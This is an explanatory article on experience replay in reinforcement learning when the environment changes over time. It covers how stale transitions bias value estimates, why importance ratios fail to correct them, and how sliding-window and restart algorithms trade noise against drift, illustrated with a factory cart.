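# Experience replay in changing environments

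## What are experience replay and non-stationarity?

Experience replay is a training technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program records each step it takes and trains on those records repeatedly, instead of using each one once. An environment is non-stationary if its responses to actions, or the rewards it gives, change over time. Replay is harder to use well in such an environment because a stored record may describe conditions that no longer exist.

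Suppose an electric cart carries parts around a factory, and its motor wears with use, so the same current produces less and less speed. A controller that learned to drive the cart when the motor was new has stored records that were accurate then but no longer describe how the motor behaves. They are mixed with records of walls, corners and loading bays, which are still accurate because those things have not moved.

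### Learning from reward

At each time step $t$, the learning program, or agent, observes a state $s_t$, which for the cart is its position, speed and load. It chooses an action $a_t$, the current it sends to the motor, and receives a reward $r_t$, perhaps a point for each delivery minus a small penalty for energy use. Everything outside the agent, including the cart's motor, is the environment. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$, given the state $s$ and action $a$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One complete step, $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, is called a transition, and an agent that uses experience replay stores these transitions.

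The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted return from time $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy could simply pick, in every state, the action with the highest value.

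Q-learning estimates those values from single transitions. After each one, the agent computes a target $y$ and moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\, Q(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The temporal-difference error, $y - Q(s,a)$, is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and all estimates starting at zero. In the first run, only the last cell's estimate changes, to 1. The middle cell's estimate rises to 0.9 in the second run, and the first cell's rises to 0.81 in the third. The reward affects the estimate of only one more cell per run, which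 is slow when a task has thousands of steps.

The update uses the best next action, whatever the agent did next. Q-learning can therefore learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, which is called off-policy learning. The data may come from older versions of the agent or from the logs of a different controller. If the agent keeps its values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers the learning rate suitably, the estimates provably converge to the best policy's values. This guarantee doesn't otherwise depend on which policy chose the actions, but it assumes that the environment's dynamics and rewards stay fixed.

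### The replay loop

Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, listed experience replay among three remedies for slow learning. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gives a fuller account. The basic algorithms used each experience once and then discarded it. Lin thought this was wasteful because some experiences are rare and others do harm, such as damaging the agent. A cart that has hit a shelf should learn what it can from the collision without having to repeat it. Lin also noted that replay works faster if the agent goes through a run backwards. In the three-cell corridor, replaying one direct run to the exit from last step to first sets all three values in one pass.

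In its common modern form the loop has five steps.

1. The agent acts in the environment, usually choosing the action with the highest estimated value and now and then a random one.
2. It stores the resulting transition in the replay buffer.
3. It samples a batch of transitions from the buffer, in the simplest version with equal probability for each.
4. It computes the temporal-difference errors on the batch and updates its value estimates to shrink them.
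5. When the buffer is full, it discards the oldest transition to make room for the newest, which makes the store a first-in-first-out buffer.

Lin's own version was smaller and favored recent data. After each complete play of a simulated survival game, the agent replayed between 12 and 4 whole runs from its latest 100, choosing more recent runs with exponentially higher probability.

The technique became standard with the deep Q-network of 2015, which combined Q-learning with a neural network and learned to play Atari games from the screen image, several of them better than human players. Its buffer held one million transitions. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues note in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) that later systems often kept this size. The network made one update for every four steps in the game, so the oldest transition in a full buffer came from a policy 250,000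 updates old. With batches of 32, for example, each transition is drawn eight times on average before it leaves the buffer (250,000 updates × 32 draws ÷ 1,000,000 transitions). Doubling the buffer size doubles the age of the oldest transition but doesn't change the average number of times each one is drawn.

Murphy gives two reasons for replay. The first, which Lin also gave, is that the agent can use each transition for several updates, so it needs less interaction with the environment. The second is that a neural network trains more stably on a batch of transitions from scattered times, because they are less correlated. Successive moments are nearly alike, so a network that trains on them in order sees a long run of almost identical examples, then a long run of different ones. An update for one state also shifts the network's estimates for others, so an hour in one aisle can distort what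 the cart has learned about the rest of the factory. Replay also guards against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data alone. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching replay off in the deep Q-network caused a severe drop in performance.

Both benefits depend on keeping old data. Including records from far back in time makes the batch varied, but it also brings in records from before a change in the environment.

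Even in a fixed environment, replay can mislead an agent if the replayed experiences misrepresent how often things happen. Lin imagines an action that brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and none the other 20%. If an agent has just escaped the penalty and replays that experience many times, it will come to rate the action as harmless, even though the experience was recorded accurately.

### Environments that change

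From the outset, Lin attached a condition to experience replay. The laws governing the environment should not change, or at least not rapidly, because if they did, past experiences could "become irrelevant or even harmful". In Lin's test world, four enemies chased the agent around a grid of 25 by 25 cells, partly at random, at 80% of its speed, but the environment was stationary because the rule by which they moved never changed. A factory floor where a motor is wearing out is non-stationary, even if the floor is empty.

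Formally, dynamics and rewards acquire a time index and become $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$ and $R_t(s,a)$. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, define a non-stationary environment as a sequence of stationary ones that share the same states and actions:

$$P_t = P_i \quad \text{and} \quad R_t = R_i \qquad \text{for } T_{i-1} < t \le T_i$$

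The times $T_i$ are change points, at which the dynamics or rewards switch abruptly. This model fits a sudden failure, such as a cart losing a drive belt, better than ordinary wear, which changes $P_t$ slightly at every step. With gradual wear, no single moment separates good records from bad ones, but a record's age is a rough guide to its error. Changes can also recur. If cold stiffens the grease in the cart's bearings every winter, last January's transitions are wrong in July and right again by December, and an agent that deleted them in spring has to collect them again.

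Whether a change counts as non-stationarity depends partly on what the agent can observe. Murphy describes a class of problems in which dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden parameter, called the context. If the cart's state included a thermometer reading, the grease would follow one fixed law, with temperature as an input. Engineers can sometimes remove non-stationarity by adding a sensor, but few carts have one for every part that may fail.

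Whether stored transitions can be corrected also depends on which part of them a change makes outdated. Motor wear alters the dynamics, so the recorded next state is wrong. If the factory raises its charge for energy, only the reward is wrong, and someone who knows the new charge can recompute the rewards in the buffer and keep everything else. The next states recorded before the motor wore can't be corrected unless the agent has a model of the wear.

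Changes also differ in how much of the environment they affect. Motor wear is global and affects nearly every transition in which the motor runs. An oil spill beside one loading bay is local, so records from the rest of the building remain accurate. The spill may still change the best action far away, since a cart that starts at the other end of the building may now do better by a different route. But each stored transition records a single step, and the agent recomputes values from these steps, so most of the stored data remains accurate after a local change, even where the best policy is different.

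Duan and colleagues tested their method on abrupt changes in dynamics by shifting the friction and joint damping of four simulated machines halfway through training, a change similar to sudden motor wear. On three of the tasks, the agent trained for one million steps with a buffer of one million transitions, so the buffer could keep every transition until the run ended. Under uniform sampling, the stale share (the fraction of sampled training data recorded before the change) would have fallen from 100% at the change to 50% at the end.

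### Two ways for a record to go stale

A transition has environment staleness if the environment would now respond differently. For example, when the motor was new, the cart recorded that full current took it from 1 to 1.5 metres per second within a second, but the same current now takes it only to 1.2. A transition has policy staleness if it is still true of the environment but was produced by an older version of the agent's policy. For example, early in training the cart braked to a halt before every corner. It now takes corners at a steady speed, but the old records of braking are still correct because braking would have the same effect as before.

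The Q-learning update shows why the two need separate treatment. For a transition recorded at time $k$, the value towards which the update moves $Q(s,a)$ is, on average,

$$R_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This expression depends on the old environment through $R_k$ and $P_k$. It does not depend on the old policy, which affected how often the agent tried action $a$, because the expression takes $a$ as given. So with a table of values, policy staleness does no lasting harm as long as the agent still covers all states and actions, but environment staleness pulls the estimates towards the values of an environment that no longer exists.

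Replaying actions from an outdated policy can also harm learning when the agent uses a neural network. Lin warned that a network trained too often on bad old actions may underestimate neighbouring good ones, and advised replaying only actions that the current policy would still take with some minimum probability. For Q-learning, minimums of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 worked about equally well, while having no minimum worked badly. Lin's other method needed a higher minimum of 0.2 because it estimates the value of the agent's current policy, so old actions distort its estimates directly. Murphy cites a more extreme example with seven states, where every reward is zero and so the correct value of every state is zero. Even there, the parameters of a simple value estimator can grow without limit when it learns from another policy's data.

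The rules of Atari games never change, so experiments on them can isolate the effect of policy staleness. Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow, a successor of the deep Q-network, on 14 games with a buffer of one million transitions. When they cut the age of the oldest policy in the buffer from 250,000 updates to 25,000, the median score rose by 16.9%. Some of that gain may have come from additional data rather than fresher policies, because the number of updates was fixed and keeping the buffer young meant collecting ten times as many game steps. With a buffer of ten million transitions, however, a tenfold cut in age from 2.5 million updates to 250,000 hurt performance on two games in which rewards are very rare, apparently because the newest policies seldom found those rewards, and data from older policies may be the agent's only record of them.

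In practice, the two kinds of staleness occur together. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, point out that an agent's data shift even in a fixed environment, because each improvement in its policy can lead it to new states. They add that the environment may also change, either by itself or through the agent's actions, as when a cart that has learned to accelerate hard wears down its motor faster. The agent relearns after such a change, so its older transitions come from both a less worn motor and an earlier policy.

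Other agents that learn are a further source of change. Suppose a second cart shares the aisles, and in state $s$ it takes action $b$ with probability $\mu_t(b \mid s)$. The dynamics that the first cart experiences are

$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu_t(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

The first cart's environment changes whenever the second cart revises its policy $\mu_t$, even if the floor, the motors and the rules of movement stay constant. A record of entering a junction while the second cart gave way becomes misleading once that cart has learned not to give way. The pursuers in Lin's grid followed a fixed rule. If they had been learning too, environment staleness would also have affected the agent's stored runs.

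## What do outdated transitions do to a learner?

If a learner samples uniformly from a buffer that contains records from before and after a change, it fits a mixture of the two environments. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved the underlying result for Q-learning with a table of values. When the agent trains on a fixed set of transitions, its estimates converge to the best values for an environment that the set's own counts define. In that environment, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$ is

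$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x} N(s,a,x)}$$

where $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of matching transitions in the set. The counts ignore dates. Let $q$ be the stale share among the records of action $a$ in state $s$. With plenty of records, the counts give approximately

$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = q\,P_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s,a) + (1-q)\,P_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a)$$

and the average recorded reward mixes in the same proportions. The agent therefore learns the best policy for an environment that follows the old rules with probability $q$ and the new rules with probability $1-q$, with a fresh draw at every step. It has never acted in such an environment.

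### How long an old payoff misleads

Suppose the factory cart chooses between two loading bays. A delivery to bay A used to earn 4 and now earns 1, while bay B always earns 2. The learner looks for the value $v$ of A that minimises the average squared error on the sampled records:

$$q(4-v)^2 + (1-q)(1-v)^2$$

The minimum is at $v = 4q + (1-q) = 1 + 3q$. The cart prefers A as long as $1+3q$ exceeds 2, so it keeps choosing the worse bay until $q$ falls below one third. More training on the same data doesn't help. At $q = 0.5$, for example, the learned value is 2.5, which is 1.5 too low for every old record and 1.5 too high for every new one, so these errors cancel.

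How quickly $q$ falls depends on how the buffer discards transitions. In a full first-in-first-out buffer of $N$ transitions, $q = 1 - n/N$ after $n$ new steps. With $N$ at one million, the cart needs about 667,000 new steps to bring $q$ down to one third. A buffer that keeps everything only dilutes the old transitions. If it held $N_0$ transitions when the environment changed, then $q = N_0/(N_0+n)$, and with $N_0$ at one million, the cart needs two million new steps to bring $q$ down to one third.

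| New steps since the change | First-in-first-out: stale share | Learned value of A | Keeps everything: stale share | Learned value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 500,000 | 50% | 2.5 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 667,000 | 33% | 2.0 | 60% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 1.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2,000,000 | 0% | 1.0 | 33% | 2.0 |

These figures assume that the change is abrupt, sampling is uniform, and the agent updates often enough for its estimates to reflect the buffer's current contents. The recorded state must also not show which environment produced a record, or a network could learn separate values for the two. Finally, the cart must try A in the same fraction of its steps as before, so that the stale share of A's records equals that of the whole buffer. This is reasonable until the cart switches, since it prefers A until then. For comparison, Q-learning without replay, at a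 learning rate of 0.1, would bring its estimate for A below 2 after 11 tries.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If A falls to 1.9 instead of 1, the cart switches only when $q$ drops below about 5%, which takes 20 million steps in a buffer that keeps everything. If A falls to −8, the cart switches after 200,000 steps. In all three cases the cart forgoes about two million in reward, assuming that it takes A at nearly every step: 1 per step for two million steps, 0.1 for 20 million, or 10 for 200,000. The total is the same because each of the million old records lies 2 above B's payoff, and A's average can't fall to B's level until new shortfalls have cancelled that surplus. A first-in-first-out buffer discards old surplus as new records arrive, so in the original example the cart forgoes only about 667,000.

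When a payoff declines gradually, the agent's estimate lags behind it instead of changing at a threshold. If the payoff falls by the same small amount at every step, the average over a full first-in-first-out buffer equals the payoff half a buffer length ago, because that is the average age of the stored transitions. An agent with a buffer of one million transitions then values its actions as they were 500,000 steps earlier. If the buffer keeps everything, the lag is half the agent's history and keeps growing.

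The same averaging affects agents that learn a model of the dynamics and use its predictions to choose actions. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the squared bias of an estimate from pooled data as $q^2M^2$, where $M$ is the difference between the old and new quantities. In the bay example $M$ is 3, which gives the same bias of $3q$. They also tested a simulated walking machine whose actuators permanently lost half their strength. Over five runs, the average return after the change was 177 when the agent trained on its full history and 323 when it trained only on its newest 10,000 transitions. In separate runs, a store of 10,000 transitions drawn evenly from the whole history did worse than the full history, at 128 against 220. Training on less data was therefore not enough to produce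 the gain, and the age of the data mattered.

An agent can sometimes still learn when a large share of its sampled data is stale. Duan and colleagues chose the largest shifts in friction and damping at which their learner still converged under uniform sampling. At the end of most runs, half of the sampled data would have been stale. With half its data stale, the cart in the example would still be choosing A. If a change is small compared with the differences in value between actions, a biased estimate may still rank the actions correctly.

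### A mixture that resembles neither environment

So far, the cart has only been slow to give up a choice that was once right. Mixing old and new transitions can also make it choose an action that was never the best. Suppose the reward at bay A drops from 10 to 0, the reward at bay B rises from 0 to 10, and the reward at bay C stays at 6. If a fraction $q$ of the replayed transitions predate the change, the learned values are $10q$ for A, $10(1-q)$ for B and 6 for C. When $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, A and B are both valued below 6, so the cart goes to C. With a full first-in-first-out buffer of one million transitions, this happens from 400,000 to 600,000 steps after the change. With a buffer that keeps everything and held one million transitions at the change, it happens from about 667,000 to 1.5 million steps after the change.

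The cart's recent deliveries all show B yielding 10, and it picks C only because the learner averages them with the old ones. C would be a sensible hedge if the agent couldn't tell which environment it was in.

When a change alters where actions lead, the mixture can contain routes that have never existed. For example, suppose a short cut has two gates in a row. Before the change, the first was open and the second shut; now the first is shut and the second open, so the cart has never been able to get through. It has still tried both gates in both periods, because it can now enter the space between them from the far end. At $q = 0.5$, each gate appears in the pooled records to have an even chance of letting the cart through on each attempt. The agent therefore expects to cross in four steps, with an average of two attempts per gate, and will prefer the short cut to a real detour of ten steps.

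The calculations above assumed the same stale share for every action, but the shares can differ widely. Suppose bay D used to give no reward and now gives 5, while the best other bay gives 2. The cart explored a lot early on and tried D 100,000 times in the million steps before the change, but it now tries D once in a hundred steps. In a buffer that keeps everything, D's learned value passes 2 when the stale share of D's records falls below 60%. That takes about 67,000 new tries, or 6.7 million steps, by which time only 13% of the whole buffer is stale. Policy staleness makes environment staleness worse in this case, because an earlier policy left many records of an action that the current policy rarely tries.

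*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an extreme example of uneven sampling from a changing environment. The environment has two states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent to the other state and one does nothing, and the environment swaps them from time to time. The agent also changes its policy, with timing that makes it almost always choose the action that currently does nothing. If the environment swaps the actions every 100 steps, a history of 400 steps contains only two crossings. All 400 records are accurate, but pooling them gives an estimated crossing time of about 100 steps, when the right action would have taken one step at any time. With swaps every 1,000 steps and a history ten times as long, the estimate rises to about 1,000. The timing is contrived, and ordinary agents will rarely be so unlucky, but the example shows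 that pooled data from environments that are easy to cross won't necessarily describe one that is easy to cross.

### How the error reaches states where nothing changed

Q-learning's use of the next state's estimated value in its target is called bootstrapping, and it passes an error in one state's value on to the states that lead there. Fujimoto and colleagues derived an exact expression for this. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the true value of an action under some policy minus the value that the buffer implies. With $P$ for the true dynamics,

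$$\varepsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big]\big[r + \gamma \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\varepsilon(s')$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the implied value of the next state and $\varepsilon(s')$ is the average error over the actions that the policy takes there. The first sum is the mismatch at the state itself, and it is zero if the records there are accurate. The second sum is the discounted error from the states that follow. A changed reward adds the difference between the true and recorded averages to the first sum.

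Suppose bays A and B are at the end of an aisle, ten steps from a junction, and a delivery ends the run. At $q = 0.8$ the cart values A at 3.4, but the most it can now earn at either bay is 2, from B. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten steps of discounting multiply both figures by about 0.90, so at the junction the aisle appears to be worth 3.07 but is really worth 1.81. If another aisle is worth 2.5 from the same junction, the cart wrongly chooses the aisle to the bays until $q$ falls below about 0.59. Nothing has changed at the junction or along either aisle, and every record from those places is correct. The temporal-difference errors there don't reveal the problem either, because each estimate agrees with the discounted estimate for the next step, which makes the errors zero.

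If a change affects every step, the errors add up. Suppose wear lowers the true reward by $\delta$ at each step, and the buffer contains only records from before the wear. The agent then overestimates its return by $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

Deleting outdated transitions doesn't immediately remove the errors they caused, because those errors are already in the agent's value estimates. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, point out that a network's weights can also preserve outdated information. If the true best values drift by at most $\Delta$ per step, an estimate the agent leaves unchanged for $\tau$ steps can be wrong by up to its original error plus $\Delta\tau$. The agent may still use that estimate in the targets for other states.

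Bootstrapping also spreads corrections. Once the cart has learned the new reward for A, it can update the junction's value by replaying its old records of the aisle, which are still accurate, without driving down the aisle again.

### Why importance ratios do not repair it

Reinforcement learning has a standard correction for data that another policy produced, called importance sampling. *Reinforcement Learning with Partially Known World Dynamics* (2013) gives the general rule: to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, weight each sample by its probability under the wanted distribution divided by its probability under the one that produced it. For a sequence of steps that an old policy $b$ generated in the old environment, the weight for a new policy $\pi$ in the new environment is

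$$\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}$$

In a fixed environment, the second fraction is always 1 and drops out, leaving the usual ratio. *PTR-PPO* (2021) notes that this ratio depends only on the policies and the recorded sequence, not on the environment's dynamics. This is convenient while the dynamics stay fixed, because the agent can record the probabilities of its own actions and needs no model of the environment. After a change, the second fraction may no longer be 1, so omitting it can make the ratio wrong.

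Suppose the cart chose A 90% of the time and B 10% before the change, and its engineers use those records to estimate what an even split would earn. The policy ratio corrects the proportions exactly and gives $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. This was correct before the change, but an even split now earns 1.5.

One-step Q-learning doesn't use the policy ratio, because its target takes the recorded action as given. Lee and Lee (2025), in *GB-DQN*, therefore leave data from old policies uncorrected and describe the learning as unbiased. This holds only for policy staleness, and they acknowledge that after the environment changes, the buffer holds a mix of old and new data that is poorly suited to training. Their method also uses importance weights to offset prioritised sampling, which draws some transitions more often than others. At full strength, these weights restore the averages that uniform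 sampling would give, which still include the stale transitions.

Correcting for a change in the environment requires weighting records of the same action differently depending on their outcomes. If full current on a ramp used to make the wheels slip 10% of the time and now does so 40% of the time, each old record of a slip needs a weight of $0.4/0.1 = 4$, and each old record without one needs $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$. The policy ratio gives both the same weight because the action was the same. To calculate the right weights, the agent must know both slip rates, but if it knew the new rate, it would hardly need the old records to learn it. It can try to estimate the ratio, but it has few new records to use just after a change. Reweighting also can't help when the new outcome never appears in the old records. For example, Bay A never gave a reward of 1 before the change, so no weighting of the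 old deliveries can produce that reward.

A trainer can reweight outdated transitions to account for changes in other agents' behavior if it knows those agents' policies. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, stored with each transition the probability that the other agents' policies gave to their actions at the time. On replay, they multiplied the loss by the current probability divided by the stored one. If a second cart gave way at a junction with probability 0.8 when the transition was recorded and now does so with probability 0.2, a record of it giving way gets a weight of 0.25. The physical dynamics cancel out of the ratio because they haven't changed. The method can't correct for a change such as a worn motor, which has no action probabilities to store. Foerster and colleagues also warn that such ratios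 can have large and unbounded variance, and that theirs is only approximate when agents can't observe the full state.

Research on evaluating recommendation policies from logs has run into the same limit. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) observe that estimates using the policy ratio are unbiased if the distributions of users and rewards stay constant, but can be substantially biased if they change. They add a second weight that selects records from matching times, such as the same weekday or season, and a reward model to account for the remaining differences. The second weight replaces the unknown environment ratio with an assumption about which periods resemble each other, so it suits regular cycles better than changes such as a broken part.

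Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, found that even a short window of past data could bias an estimate so much that its confidence interval was invalid. Their method uses old data to predict rewards and new data to correct the predictions, rather than averaging old and new rewards. For bay A, the prediction from old records is 4, and rewards from new deliveries average 3 less, so the corrected estimate is 1, regardless of how much of the data is old. The correction still uses the policy ratio, but it doesn't need the environment ratio because it uses only new records. The method assumes that the change points are known, and a poor prediction from old data makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

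## How much past experience should an agent keep?

An agent that can't correct its outdated records can still discard them by age. If it keeps only recent records, few will be outdated, but estimates averaged over so few records are noisy. A longer history makes the estimates steadier but less current. The best length of history depends on how noisy the data are and how fast the environment changes.

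### Balancing noise against drift

Suppose wear lowers the cart's average reward for some action by $d$ at every step, and each reward it observes differs from the average by random noise with standard deviation $s$. The cart takes the action at every step and estimates its current reward as the mean of the last $W$ observations. Averaging shrinks the noise to a standard error of $s/\sqrt{W}$. However, like the average over a full buffer, the mean lags about half a window behind, which adds an error of about $dW/2$. Adding the two gives a rough total error:

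$$E(W) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{W}} + \frac{dW}{2}$$

The total is smallest where its derivative, $-s/(2W^{3/2}) + d/2$, equals zero. This gives

$$W = \left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^{2/3} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E = \tfrac{3}{2}\, s^{2/3} d^{1/3}$$

With $s = 1$ and $d = 0.001$, the best window is 100 observations.

| Window $W$ | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
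| 100 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.500 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.000 | 5.01 |

This sum is a heuristic because it adds a standard error, the typical size of a random error, to a bias, which always points the same way. Minimising the average squared error, $s^2/W + d^2W^2/4$, gives a window of about 126 instead. The best window scales the same way in both versions, shrinking to a quarter if the drift becomes eight times faster.

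The window is measured in observations of one action. If the cart takes the action only every eighth step, the reward drifts by 0.008 between observations, and the best window is 25 observations, which span 200 steps. The error doubles to 0.30. A rarely tried action therefore needs records from further back, and a buffer with one age limit for all actions can't give each one its best window. The formula also assumes that the noise is independent between observations. If the noise comes in runs of ten nearly identical values, 100 observations carry as much information as ten independent ones, and the best window grows to about 215.

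### Variation budgets and dynamic regret

Few environments drift at a constant rate. Theorists therefore often limit the total change over a run of $T$ steps, which they call the variation budget. For rewards, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* defines it as

$$B_r = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max \left| R_{t+1} - R_t \right|$$

where the maximum is over all states and actions. A second budget, $B_p$, adds up the largest changes in the next-state probabilities in the same way. If the reward at a loading bay falls by 0.5, it uses up 0.5 of the budget whether it falls at once or over 1,000 steps.

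Dynamic regret measures how much less total reward an agent gets in a changing environment than it would by following the best policy at each step. Static regret compares the agent only with the best single policy for the whole run. Suppose a cart chooses between two bays at each of $T$ steps. The first bay gives a reward of 1 per step during the first half of the run and 0 during the second, and the other bay does the reverse. A cart that always uses the first bay gets $T/2$, which is the most any fixed choice can get, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is $T/2$, because the best policy would switch bays halfway through and get $T$.

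With only one state, the same paper sets the window at $A^{1/3}(T/B_r)^{2/3}$ steps, where $A$ is the number of actions. Under steady drift, $B_r$ is about $dT$, so the window becomes $A^{1/3}d^{-2/3}$. For eight actions and $d = 0.001$, the window is 200 steps, the same as for the action the cart takes every eighth step.

The dynamic regret is then at most $B_r^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Under steady drift, this bound is $(Ad)^{1/3}$ per step, however long the run. The bound per step shrinks towards zero only if the environment's total change grows more slowly than the length of the run.

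### Sliding windows and restarts

With several states, the agent must also estimate where its actions lead. The paper's sliding-window algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, counts outcomes over the last $W$ steps and finds the environments consistent with those counts, allowing for sampling error. It then follows the best policy for the most rewarding of these environments. This optimism makes it try actions for which it has little recent data.

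A plain sliding window can fail because combining accurate records from different times can make an easy move between states look almost impossible, as in the earlier two-state example. The algorithm therefore also considers environments whose next-state probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by an extra margin. This margin adds to the regret and changes the best window length, which now scales with the square root of $T/(B_r+B_p+1)$ instead of its 2/3 power.

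Restart algorithms periodically discard everything. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RestartQ-UCB, a form of Q-learning that stores value estimates and running totals but no transitions. It works in episodes of $H$ steps and groups them into epochs. At the start of each epoch, it resets the value of every action to the maximum reward the agent could earn in the rest of an episode. An action's value stays high until the agent has tried it often enough to estimate it more accurately, so each restart makes the agent explore again. The restart also removes existing errors from the value estimates.

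The best epoch lasts about $(SA)^{1/3}H^{2/3}(T/\Delta)^{2/3}$ steps, where $S$ is the number of states and $\Delta$ is the total budget for changes in rewards and dynamics. The power is again 2/3, so eight times as much change makes it a quarter as long.

The two algorithms and their variants require different information in advance. In the table, $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $D_{\max}$ is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to travel between the two states furthest apart, measured at the time when this number is largest.

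| Algorithm | What it discards | What it must know about the run | Bound on dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWUCRL2-CW | Records older than the window | $T$, $B_r$, $B_p$ | $\tilde O\big(D_{\max}(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/4}S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{3/4}\big)$ |
| BORL | The same, with windows chosen by trial | $T$ | Same as SWUCRL2-CW |
| RestartQ-UCB | Everything, on a schedule | $T$, $\Delta$ | $\tilde O\big(S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}HT^{2/3}\big)$ |
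| Double-Restart Q-UCB | Everything, with schedules chosen by trial | $T$ | $\tilde O\big(S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}HT^{2/3} + H^{3/4}T^{3/4}\big)$ |

If an engineer sets the sliding window without knowing the budgets, the bound grows in proportion to them and guarantees nothing once they reach about $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 in a run of a million steps. BORL avoids this by splitting the run into blocks, trying a different window length and margin in each, and favouring settings that have earned more reward. Double-Restart Q-UCB chooses the number of epochs in the same way.

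Some earlier restart methods needed to know how much the environment would change within each interval. Mao and colleagues showed that knowing the total change is enough. Their original algorithm added a bonus for possible change, but the bonus was the same for every action, so they could drop it without worsening the regret bound. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $S^{1/3}A^{1/3}\Delta^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, so RestartQ-UCB is within a factor of about $H^{1/3}$ of the best possible. The sliding-window bound still grew with $T^{3/4}$ when they converted it to their episodic setting.

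Not knowing the budget worsens the bound most when the environment changes little over a long run, because the extra $T^{3/4}$ term then dominates. This term is avoidable in theory. Mao and colleagues report that a later algorithm by Wei and Luo achieves a $T^{2/3}$ bound without knowing the budget, but its bound grows faster with $H$, and it must maintain many copies of the learner at once.

These bounds describe how regret grows in the worst case, so an algorithm with a good bound can still waste much of its experience. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) found that RestartQ-UCB often restarted, and had to relearn everything, while its current policy was still earning the maximum reward. They proposed three changes.

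- **Partial restarts** raise each learned value only by the largest amount that the true best value could have changed, which the agent calculates from the variation budgets.
- **Adaptive restarts** happen only when relearning should pay for itself in the time left.
- **Selective restarts** adjust only the values of the actions that led to a surprising outcome.

The adaptive rule compares the expected reward from carrying on with the expected reward from restarting. Suppose the agent controlling the cart currently earns 90 per window of episodes, earned 100 at its best, and earned 40 in the window when it was first learning. With $n$ windows left, its expected reward is $90n$ if it carries on and $40 + 100(n-1)$ if it restarts, so it restarts only if more than six windows remain. The agent must know when the run will end to apply this rule.

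Nonaka and colleagues ran five trials in each test environment. In randomly generated environments with five states and five actions, partial and adaptive restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74% compared with RestartQ-UCB. In a task with rare rewards and an abrupt change every 1,001 episodes, they cut it by 45%. Selective restarts cut it by 91% in that task, but some of the gain may have come from the different learning algorithm they ran on. None of the three methods has a new regret guarantee, and the adaptive rule misses any change that doesn't lower the agent's reward. For example, if a better loading bay opened, the cart would keep using the old one.

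### Buffer size in fixed environments

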